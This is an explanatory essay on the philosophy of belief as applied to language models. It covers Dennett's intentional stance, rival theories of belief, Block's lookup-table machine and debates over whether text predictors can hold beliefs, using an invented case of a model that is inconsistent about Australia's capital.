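# Belief in language models: the intentional stance and task-relative attribution

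## What a belief is and what a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. People who use these programs, and many who study them, explain the output by saying what the model believes, for example that it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or doesn't realise the shop has closed. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements can be literally true. If some can, a further question is whether a model believes something outright or only for a given task, where a task is whatever someone asks the model to do with a piece of information.

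This invented example, which later sections use again, shows why someone might ask what a language model believes. A user asks one model about the capital of Australia in four ways, starting a new conversation each time. When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", the model answers Canberra. It also picks Canberra from a list of four cities and marks the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. But when the user asks for a plan for three days in Australia's capital, with flights and a hotel, the model plans a flight to Sydney and three nights by the harbour, and never mentions Canberra. The user repeats all four requests a hundred times and gets the same pattern, so chance doesn't explain it.

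The model answered Canberra three times and Sydney once, but the Sydney answer is the only one that anybody would have acted on by spending money. The model may believe one of these answers, believe both, or not fully believe either. Or there may be no answer to what it believes until we specify the task, which is the idea of task-relative belief. Choosing among these views requires some account of what a belief is and what happens in the program.

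### What a belief does

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than ordinary English speakers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised 2023) describes belief as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. In this sense, people believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, mostly without thinking about either. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what "snow is white" and its German translation both express.

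Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a traveller who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a mistake, but one who only wishes it were has not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as belief's own standard of correctness, and a false belief as defective.

Beliefs also produce action, but only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. Similarly, the plan for the trip to Sydney could come from a false belief about the capital, or from a true belief combined with some other aim, such as giving visitors the kind of holiday most visitors enjoy. We can't tell which from a single piece of behaviour.

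Beliefs combine to produce new beliefs. A person who believes that Canberra is the capital, and that parliament sits in the capital, will normally come to believe that parliament sits in Canberra. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) characterize beliefs by what typically causes them (mostly evidence), what they cause a person to do, and how they interact with other mental states. They also describe a way to measure a belief's effects. Experimenters give some smokers ordinary cigarettes and others cigarettes without nicotine, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. In a 2015 study that used this design, believing that the cigarette contained nicotine reduced cravings more than the nicotine itself did.

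Beliefs vary in strength, which philosophers and economists write as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to measure this number is with a bet. For example, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open. Bets work badly on language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model cannot collect its winnings, and nobody knows whether it would care about them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead treats the degree of belief as a hidden number and examines whether that number, together with an intelligible set of preferences, predicts what the model does.

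When a language model correctly names the capital of France, it is natural to say that it knows the capital, but the answer does not show that the word "knows" applies. On the traditional view, knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and well supported, so a model that knew the capital would also have a belief about it. *Are language models rational?* sets out the argument that models have beliefs because they know such facts, and finds it too simple, because the argument would have to show that the model has internal states that are beliefs, and even in a human mind many states that represent the world are not beliefs.

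Acceptance is closely related to belief. A climber may believe that a ladder is sound but still refuse to rely on it until she has checked it, because a fall could seriously injure her. People can accept something as settled for one purpose and leave it open for another without changing what they believe. Anyone who wants to make belief itself relative to a task has to consider this possibility.

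Saying something is different from believing it. People say things they don't believe, and they keep some beliefs to themselves, as in the Stanford entry's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. Whether language models say anything at all is also disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) reports a milder position, on which a chatbot makes only "quasi-assertions", outputs that users treat as if they were claims about the world. Neither view settles whether models have beliefs, because most theories of belief leave room for beliefs in infants and dogs, which assert nothing.

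Most of the accounts of belief below do not require consciousness, which Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls "a far trickier case than belief". A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and evidently no present experience makes this true of her. But some philosophers count feelings, such as felt surprise at finding oneself wrong, among the marks of a belief. On their view, a system that felt nothing would not fully fit the pattern of belief.

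### Three families of theory

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that stands for it and plays the right role in thought and action. Schwitzgebel (2022), who rejects the view, says in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that it is probably the dominant one among academic philosophers. On the most literal version, the mind stores something like a sentence and retrieves it when it becomes relevant. A representationalist faced with the four answers would look inside the model for a state that stands for Canberra's being the capital. Finding one would not be enough, since the model might not use it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes the usual check, which is to alter the state directly and see whether the output changes as expected. If altering it changed the first three answers but not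 the trip, the representationalist could say that the model believes the capital is Canberra but failed to retrieve the belief when planning, much as people forget what they know under pressure. If a second state stood for Sydney's being the capital and steered the trip, the representationalist might say that the model believes both. Representationalists generally accept that a mind can have contradictory beliefs, because nothing prevents it from storing two sentences that conflict.

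Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and react as if it were true, whatever the underlying mechanism. The Stanford entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives on Earth and becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has any idea what is in his head. Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of the view, compares believing to having a personality trait, because a person can match the profile closely or only in part. He once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend, then for some years could pick it out from similar names but not recall it, and eventually could not do even that. There was no single moment when he lost the belief. He also mentions a person who would say that a road runs north-south if asked in one way and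 east-west if asked in another, which is about as close as a human case comes to the invented model. He says such people are in between believing and not believing, and the same would presumably be true of the invented model.

He also holds a view he calls pragmatism about belief, on which fully believing something takes more than being ready to say it. One also has to live accordingly. This gives the trip more weight, so the three correct quiz answers count for less than a three-to-one majority would suggest.

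Representationalists object that a dispositional account describes the pattern without explaining it. Schwitzgebel answers that no one thinks extraversion needs an inner switch set to "E". He adds that anyone who says a person "believes both" of two conflicting things must specify in which respects he acts on each, and that the dispositions then give the whole account. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute that his revised dispositionalism succeeds, including its claim to handle in-between cases better than representationalism.

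According to the third family, interpretationism, a system has a belief if and only if attributing it, as part of a rational pattern, predicts or explains the system's behaviour well enough. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Like dispositionalists, interpretationists are interested in patterns of behaviour, but they ask how an outside observer could interpret the whole pattern at once. For the invented model, "it believes the capital is Canberra" predicts the first three outputs but not the fourth, while "it believes the capital is Sydney" predicts only the fourth. "It believes the capital is Canberra and wants to send visitors where visitors like to go" covers all four, but it adds a desire for which there is so far no other evidence.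 One could look for evidence by asking for trips to the capitals of Turkey and Brazil and seeing whether the plans lead to Istanbul and Rio de Janeiro. Sometimes two sets of attributions will account for the behaviour equally well, and Davidson and Dennett both accept that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

A persistent worry about interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that even thermometers might have beliefs and desires on some pure versions of the view, where being interpretable is enough to have them. Supplemented versions add background conditions that could exclude thermometers.

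### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model given the text "New Orleans is in" should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". The program selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A chatbot writes everything this way.

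A language model computes with two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are set during training, hold what the model has learned, and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are temporary, and the model uses its weights to compute them anew for each text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how the two interact. The model applies its weights once for every token, so eleven tokens take eleven passes. In each pass, the token's activations go through a stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. When the text reads "Michael Jordan plays", one step combines "Michael" and "Jordan", another retrieves associated facts from the weights, and "basketball" becomes a likely continuation.

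Something similar presumably happens with Australia and its capital. But the output the weights produce depends on the whole context, meaning all the text that precedes that output, and the mechanism doesn't guarantee that a request for hotels will call up the same association as a quiz question.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers feed the model passages from a vast body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights slightly to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning then makes the model better at conversation, typically by having people or other AI systems rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour highly rated ones. Pre-training doesn't directly reward truth. Some sceptics conclude that a program whose basic operation is predicting sequences cannot really know or believe anything.

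Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this objection confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time, because doing so helps. The reply shows that a trained predictor could track truth, but not that any given model does, or that it does so in every kind of text. For example, training on geography textbooks rewards a model for continuing "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but holiday writing about Australia presumably discusses Sydney much more than Canberra.

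Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, either because they were trained to or because the prompt tells them to. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), for instance, instructs models to think step by step before rating from 0 to 10 how far chatbots have minds of their own. The reasoning becomes part of the context, so every later token can depend on it. If the invented model wrote "Australia's capital is Canberra" before it began to plan, it might well put the hotel there instead.

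### Model, instance and persona

In "the model believes", "the model" can refer to more than one thing. Strictly, the model is the set of trained weights or, as Beckmann and Butlin put it, the abstract function that the weights and architecture define. An instance is those weights running on one context, such as a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance to distinguish it from the hardware, since a chip can serve many conversations at once and a conversation can move between servers in different states. Each new conversation starts from the same point, with no trace of the others unless someone puts it into the text.

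A persona is the character that a model's outputs express. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a story as readily as it answers a question. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what David knows and Linda does not. If it writes a sentence that expresses Linda's false belief, it has not made an error. A fine-tuned chatbot speaks by default as a helpful assistant, which is also a persona, and a user can ask for another. If the user asks it to play a schoolboy who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital.

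The Australian example involves one model, and nothing suggests that the persona changed. But there were four conversations, and so four instances, each of which gave only one answer, so no instance contradicted itself. The example doesn't show how the instance that planned three nights in Sydney would have answered if the user had then asked it, in the same conversation, for the capital of Australia. Anyone who takes the believer to be the instance needs to know this.

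## The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at Tufts University, developed the best-known version of interpretationism. He began with the practical question of how to predict what something will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He pointed out that this definition doesn't imply that such systems really have beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, arguing that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, and in a great many cases, is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

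### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move by taking what Dennett calls the physical stance, which means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The player would have to follow the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but no human could do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it is unplugged.

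Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Similarly, a player with a copy of the chess program could follow its instructions to work out the move. These predictions fail when a part breaks, and knowing a clock's design doesn't help predict what it will do when filled with liquid helium.

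Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player can still work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. It requires much less information than the design stance but is riskier, because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Either a blown fuse or a weakness in the program can therefore make the prediction wrong. One person can use all three stances on the same machine, taking the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

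### From rationality to a prediction

The procedure in *True Believers* has four steps. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer next works out what it ought to want, on the same grounds, and finally predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

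Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to include all the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A woman who has spent an hour in a room will know who else was there. She won't know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although she could easily have counted, because it doesn't matter to her. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because Jones told him so, and because he correctly believes that Jones is clever and didn't mean to deceive him. So any believer has mostly true beliefs. To attribute desires, the observer starts with a short list of basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. The observer also starts by assuming that the system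 is fully rational, so that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and lowers this standard as the system's behaviour requires.

The chess computer's goals are to checkmate its opponent and win pieces, the rules limit its moves, and its information includes the position on the board. Suppose the human player leaves a knight undefended, but the computer would lose a rook four moves after taking it. She should predict that the computer will leave the knight alone if she thinks it can see that far ahead, but take it if earlier games have shown that it looks only two moves ahead. Often no single move stands out, but the stance still reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

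The same procedure works on a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17. The thermostat ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it warmer, so it will turn on the boiler. The prediction is correct, but the design stance gives it just as easily. Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but then partly retracts them because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different connections it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, some geography from which it can conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and gives more reason to say that its states are about the heat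 in this room. Dennett thinks there is no point at which real representation begins in this series, which runs from the simple thermostat to a person.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a general account of what makes a pattern real, in answer to a sceptic who accepts all of this but still regards beliefs as a convenient fiction. He had a computer print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, forming five black bars. The computer then added random errors, at rates that varied between pictures. At 1 per cent the bars are obvious, at 25 per cent they are still easy to see, and at 50 per cent they have disappeared.

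Sending an exact copy of one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. It can be shorter to describe the bars and then identify the dots that don't fit. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot report, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong and the errors are random, information theory shows that the best possible code needs on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per dot, plus a few bits to describe the bars. For the whole picture, identifying the errors takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent, so the pattern is still real when a quarter of the dots contradict it. At 50 per cent it takes 900 bits, so the description saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

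Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one could play chess. An observer could predict what such an arrangement will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. An observer who realized that it was playing chess could instead look for the best move and predict which cells would light up to announce it. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but she could do the whole calculation in her head. Dennett thinks that predicting people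 by their beliefs saves about as much work. We can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but we could not hope to do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Physicists get correct results by calculating with an object's centre of gravity, even though nobody could find it by cutting the object open. He contrasts this with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He takes beliefs seriously because, like centres of gravity, they are useful for describing real events. He notes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see in human affairs, though some people have by selling them.

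This separates him from representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, who argued that the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if sentence-like structures in the brain produce it. Dennett replies with a second set of pictures. To make them, the computer scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step specified bars. Dennett argues that many small processes in the brain, none of which resembles a belief, could similarly combine to produce behaviour that fits a pattern of beliefs.

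The account also allows two observers to use different patterns. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot in a picture by assuming the picture shows plain bars, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as error and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but he has to do a lot of calculation for each bet. Brown may say that his is the real pattern, but Jones can reply that he makes as much money as Brown because his quicker method lets him place more bets. Which pattern to use depends on how much errors matter and how much time the observer has.

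### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

Dennett's rule of attributing the beliefs a system ought to have is close to what other philosophers call the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the discussion to W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator facing a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator tries "Lo, a rabbit", which makes sense only if she assumes the speaker has noticed the rabbit too. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, turned this into a method for finding out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes his proposal to start from the sentences a speaker accepts as true. The interpreter then assumes the speaker is mostly right, because without such an assumption she could explain any utterance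 by a strange belief as well as by a strange meaning.

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how we could use all the physical facts about an ordinary man called Karl, including his history, to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis's principle of charity is to represent Karl as believing and wanting what we would in his place. If Karl grew up among people who told him that Sydney was the capital of Australia, we should take him to believe it, as we would have, even though it is false. A separate principle requires that his beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. In a postscript, Lewis (1983) admits that he stated the problem too individualistically, by treating Karl apart from others of his kind.

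Davidson's method applies only to speakers, and he denied that creatures without language have beliefs. Dennett applies the intentional stance to a mouse that sees a cat by one hole and cheese by another, and confidently predicts which way the mouse will go. He treats speech as more behaviour to predict, though also as unusually good evidence of what the speaker believes.

### Why the lectern has no beliefs

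If beliefs only had to fit a thing's behaviour, everything would have beliefs. Dennett raised this problem himself while lecturing in Oxford. The lectern in front of him, he said, could count as a perfectly rational agent which believes that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Whatever a thing does, one can say that it wanted to do that and believed it was doing it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a similar objection to Lewis's two principles, that on one way of applying them any behaviour would confirm them.

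Dennett replies that we learn nothing new by attributing beliefs to the lectern. We already knew it would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to match. "It stays where it is" makes the same prediction in fewer words, so by the standard of *Real Patterns*, the belief only makes the description longer. But with people, an observer can work out someone's beliefs from what she did yesterday and use them to predict what she will do tomorrow in a new situation. Such predictions can also fail. We can always save an attribution by adding further beliefs, for instance that a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But each added belief makes the description longer, and at some point it is no better than a list of what she did.

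This reply seems to count against the thermostat too, since "it switches on below 20 degrees" lets us predict everything we could predict from its beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett drew that conclusion in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He allows talk of belief only where it unites cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single chemical process accounts for just those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. One mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so it fails the test. Dennett prefers to keep the thermostat as the simplest case on a scale. His answer to the lectern works better with Bennett's condition added, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the lectern is excluded but the thermostat is not.

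### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person but, Block claims, have "the intelligence of a toaster". Because English has a finite number of words, people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the user replies, it repeats the process with the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. A programmer has therefore already thought of every clever remark the machine makes.

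Block was attacking definitions of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but his argument also threatens Dennett's account of belief. An observer could predict the machine very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and wishes. If predictability is all there is to belief, the machine has beliefs. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man would play brilliantly, but this would be no evidence that he could play chess.

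*True Believers* suggests a reply, although it does not discuss the machine. Dennett argues that as a system's abilities grow, the number of cases it must handle grows far faster, and that no brain or computer could store them all one by one. If a user had only a hundred things to choose from at each of thirty turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that can talk sensibly about whatever comes up must therefore have some compact and general way of representing the world, so success in predicting its behavior with the intentional stance is good evidence about its internal structure.

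However, Block is attacking a definition of belief that would count his machine as a believer, so the machine only has to be possible in principle, even if nobody could build it. It also doesn't help Dennett that the machine would have nothing to say in the second hour, since the programmers could have written a longer list. Dennett can either accept that the machine believes things, which most people find hard to accept, or say that how a system produces its behaviour also matters, which means giving up the claim that predictability is all there is to belief. His argument about numbers supports using the stance to test for belief in real systems, but it doesn't show that believing consists in passing the test.

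### Useful fiction or fact

Critics often call Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning that he treats beliefs as tools for prediction and not as anything real. They worry that whether a system has beliefs would then depend on who is observing it. An engineer who understands thermostats doesn't need to attribute beliefs to them, and a sufficiently clever observer might not need to attribute beliefs to us. Robert Nozick suggested Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and it would be odd if their arrival meant that people no longer had beliefs.

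Dennett answers that even these Martians would be missing something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move and his voice will sound. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what those ways have in common, they have overlooked a fact about how markets work. In another example, a Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner on the phone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Without the idea of belief, he could not understand how the human had made the prediction.

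How well the intentional stance would work is a matter of fact, whether or not anyone chooses to adopt it. This answers the objection that beliefs exist only because an observer attributes them. A representationalist can still say that the pattern is only the best evidence of a belief, not the belief itself. Dennett called his position a mild realism in 1981. Ten years later, he thought the view was clearer than the labels "realism" and "instrumentalism", and left the choice between them to anyone who still found them helpful.

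### Rival interpretations

If observers can choose between patterns, they may come to disagree about what someone believes. *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a complete interpretation of a woman called Ella. They agree on most points and have predicted her behaviour about equally well over the years. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if she does, it need not follow that Brown understood her better. Jones may attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If neither can find a pattern in his own mistakes that would let him improve his predictions, there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

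Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can be correct, but he thought this was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett finds the comparison misleading, because 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius never lead to different predictions about the water, while Brown and Jones made different predictions about whether Ella would live. A technical comment in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* suggests a possible way to identify a single best pattern. Given enough data from a source, a method exists for constructing the smallest model that predicts the source as well as any model can. If that model were always unique, there would be one best pattern, but the comment adds that nobody had yet proved this. Even a proof might not settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones, because both gave up some accuracy to get a description they could use.

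Dennett thinks such conflicts hardly ever arise for whole human beings, because people do so much that two very different interpretations are unlikely to fit all of it. They are more common in small areas where a person is not quite rational. According to *Intentional Systems*, when someone sincerely says one thing and acts on another, the assumption that people are rational conflicts with the assumption that they are right about what they believe. Choosing either assumption leaves something unexplained. *True Believers* concludes that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, but that it is a fact that the interpretation has failed, and there is an objective explanation of why.

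### How accurate, and over what range

Dennett never says how often the predictions must come true. In 1971 he bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, allowing for some who misheard or refused to cooperate. He did not mean nine hundred as a threshold, and he argued against setting one. He imagines a population of poor chess players whose games contain three illegal moves on average, all unnoticed. They are playing chess and making mistakes, and it would be absurd to say that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. In his view, it would be the same error to include a fixed quota of irrationality in a theory of belief. This explains why a believer can fall short of the standard of rationality, but not how far short a system can fall before it stops being a believer.

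Dennett is also indefinite about how wide a range of situations the predictions must cover. A true believer is "reliably and voluminously" predictable, which suggests many kinds of situation. Yet he counts the chess computer, which only plays chess, as an intentional system, while calling its rationality "pinched and artificial". He also considers a creature that draws a simple inference (if A then B; A; therefore B) about some subjects and not about others. He says we could still predict it by giving it a separate rule for each subject on which it draws the inference. But as such exceptions multiply, the predictions become harder to make and less certain, and at some point, which he doesn't specify, the observer is no longer assuming rationality and has gone back to the design stance.

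## Whether the intentional stance gives language models beliefs

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has beliefs. If we can predict language models in this way, it follows that they have beliefs. Some critics reject Dennett's account of belief, and others deny that we can predict language models in this way.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) state the premise about belief precisely in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes them, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". To show that a chatbot has beliefs, someone therefore has to specify a set of beliefs and desires, derive predictions from it and find that they mostly come true. It isn't enough that people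 find it convenient to talk about the chatbot's beliefs. A chatbot's actions are mainly text, although some chatbots can also search the web or make bookings. Goldstein and Lederman, like Dennett, leave open how often the predictions can fail.

Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them. He thinks a system has beliefs if the best theory of its behaviour needs them, whether or not anything inside the system resembles a stored sentence. He and Lederman call their view "objective interpretationism" and don't regard such beliefs as merely "as if".

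List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what being able to drive consists in. Representationalists could accept this weaker premise. It also makes Block's machine easier to deal with, because finding the stored list of conversations would outweigh the evidence of its sensible replies. But the argument then shows only that models probably have beliefs, and other evidence could outweigh that too.

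### Can a text predictor believe anything?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts that belief talk can be useful but denies that simple chatbots believe anything. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan doesn't object if Alice casually says that they both knew. People also say that a phone thinks it's in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes it too seriously. But in his view BOT doesn't "really" know where Burundi is.

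When Shanahan asks whether a language model "really" knows something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word "know" once we had learned more about the system, not raising a metaphysical question. We would learn that the model predicts the next word in the same way whether it is completing a sentence about the first person on the Moon, a sentence about Frodo Baggins or a nursery rhyme, even though readers know that Neil Armstrong was real and Frodo wasn't. Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, anyone who knew that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would also know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

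The nursery rhyme shows that these are different kinds of knowledge, but not that a system can't have both. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that a program trained to predict text may do so by tracking the truth. In a 2025 paper that List quotes, they call whether models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter".

Shanahan anticipates this reply. He allows that training may produce complicated inner mechanisms, but argues that they cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the words they predict, because the model has no access to anything outside the text. This seems too strong. People mostly write that Burundi is south of Rwanda because it is, so a model that was often wrong about African geography would also be bad at predicting what people write about it. Training therefore has some tendency to favour truth, though more for some kinds of text than others.

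List also replies that a system can have several correct descriptions at once. We can describe a person as a collection of neurons or as someone who keeps her promises, and a computer as a set of microchips or as a machine running a spreadsheet. So a correct account of how a model predicts tokens doesn't rule out an account in terms of beliefs. But to show that the belief account works, we need evidence about how well it predicts what models do.

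### Predicting a model by its beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that interpretationists can judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of situations it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. By these standards, an apple has no desire to reach the ground, for much the same reason that Dennett's lectern has no beliefs. By contrast, attributing a desire for coffee to someone also lets us predict that she will stop wanting one after several cups.

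In one of their examples, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The model might answer that Lu teaches, does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would involve the training data and the weights, but nobody could use it to work out the answer in advance. We can predict the answer much more easily by supposing that the model believes the user's statement and has ordinary beliefs about historians. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

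Lederman and Mahowald accept that the model's answers about Lu could be so inconsistent that attributing beliefs about Lu to it would no longer help. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, it would have no beliefs. They compare isolated failures to shivering and slips of the tongue, which we explain by physiology without concluding that people lack beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests the premise about prediction and gets good results for the most capable models it examines.

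### A new name for Robespierre

Anyone who denies that language models have beliefs needs another explanation of the models' behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Ted Chiang compare the models to libraries and similar technologies, which pass on what people have written but have no opinions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. They begin by defending it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before.

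When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy also refers to him, even if the page fell into a faulty copier by accident. The copy inherits its meaning from text that someone with beliefs and intentions wrote, and Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. New sentences can have it too. A crude program that swaps names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words and grammar come from human writing. So bibliotechnism can explain how new sentences have meaning.

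It is harder to explain how a language model could refer to someone with a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, the name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training data. On the standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to something, so the example would be easy to explain if GPT-4 had such an intention.

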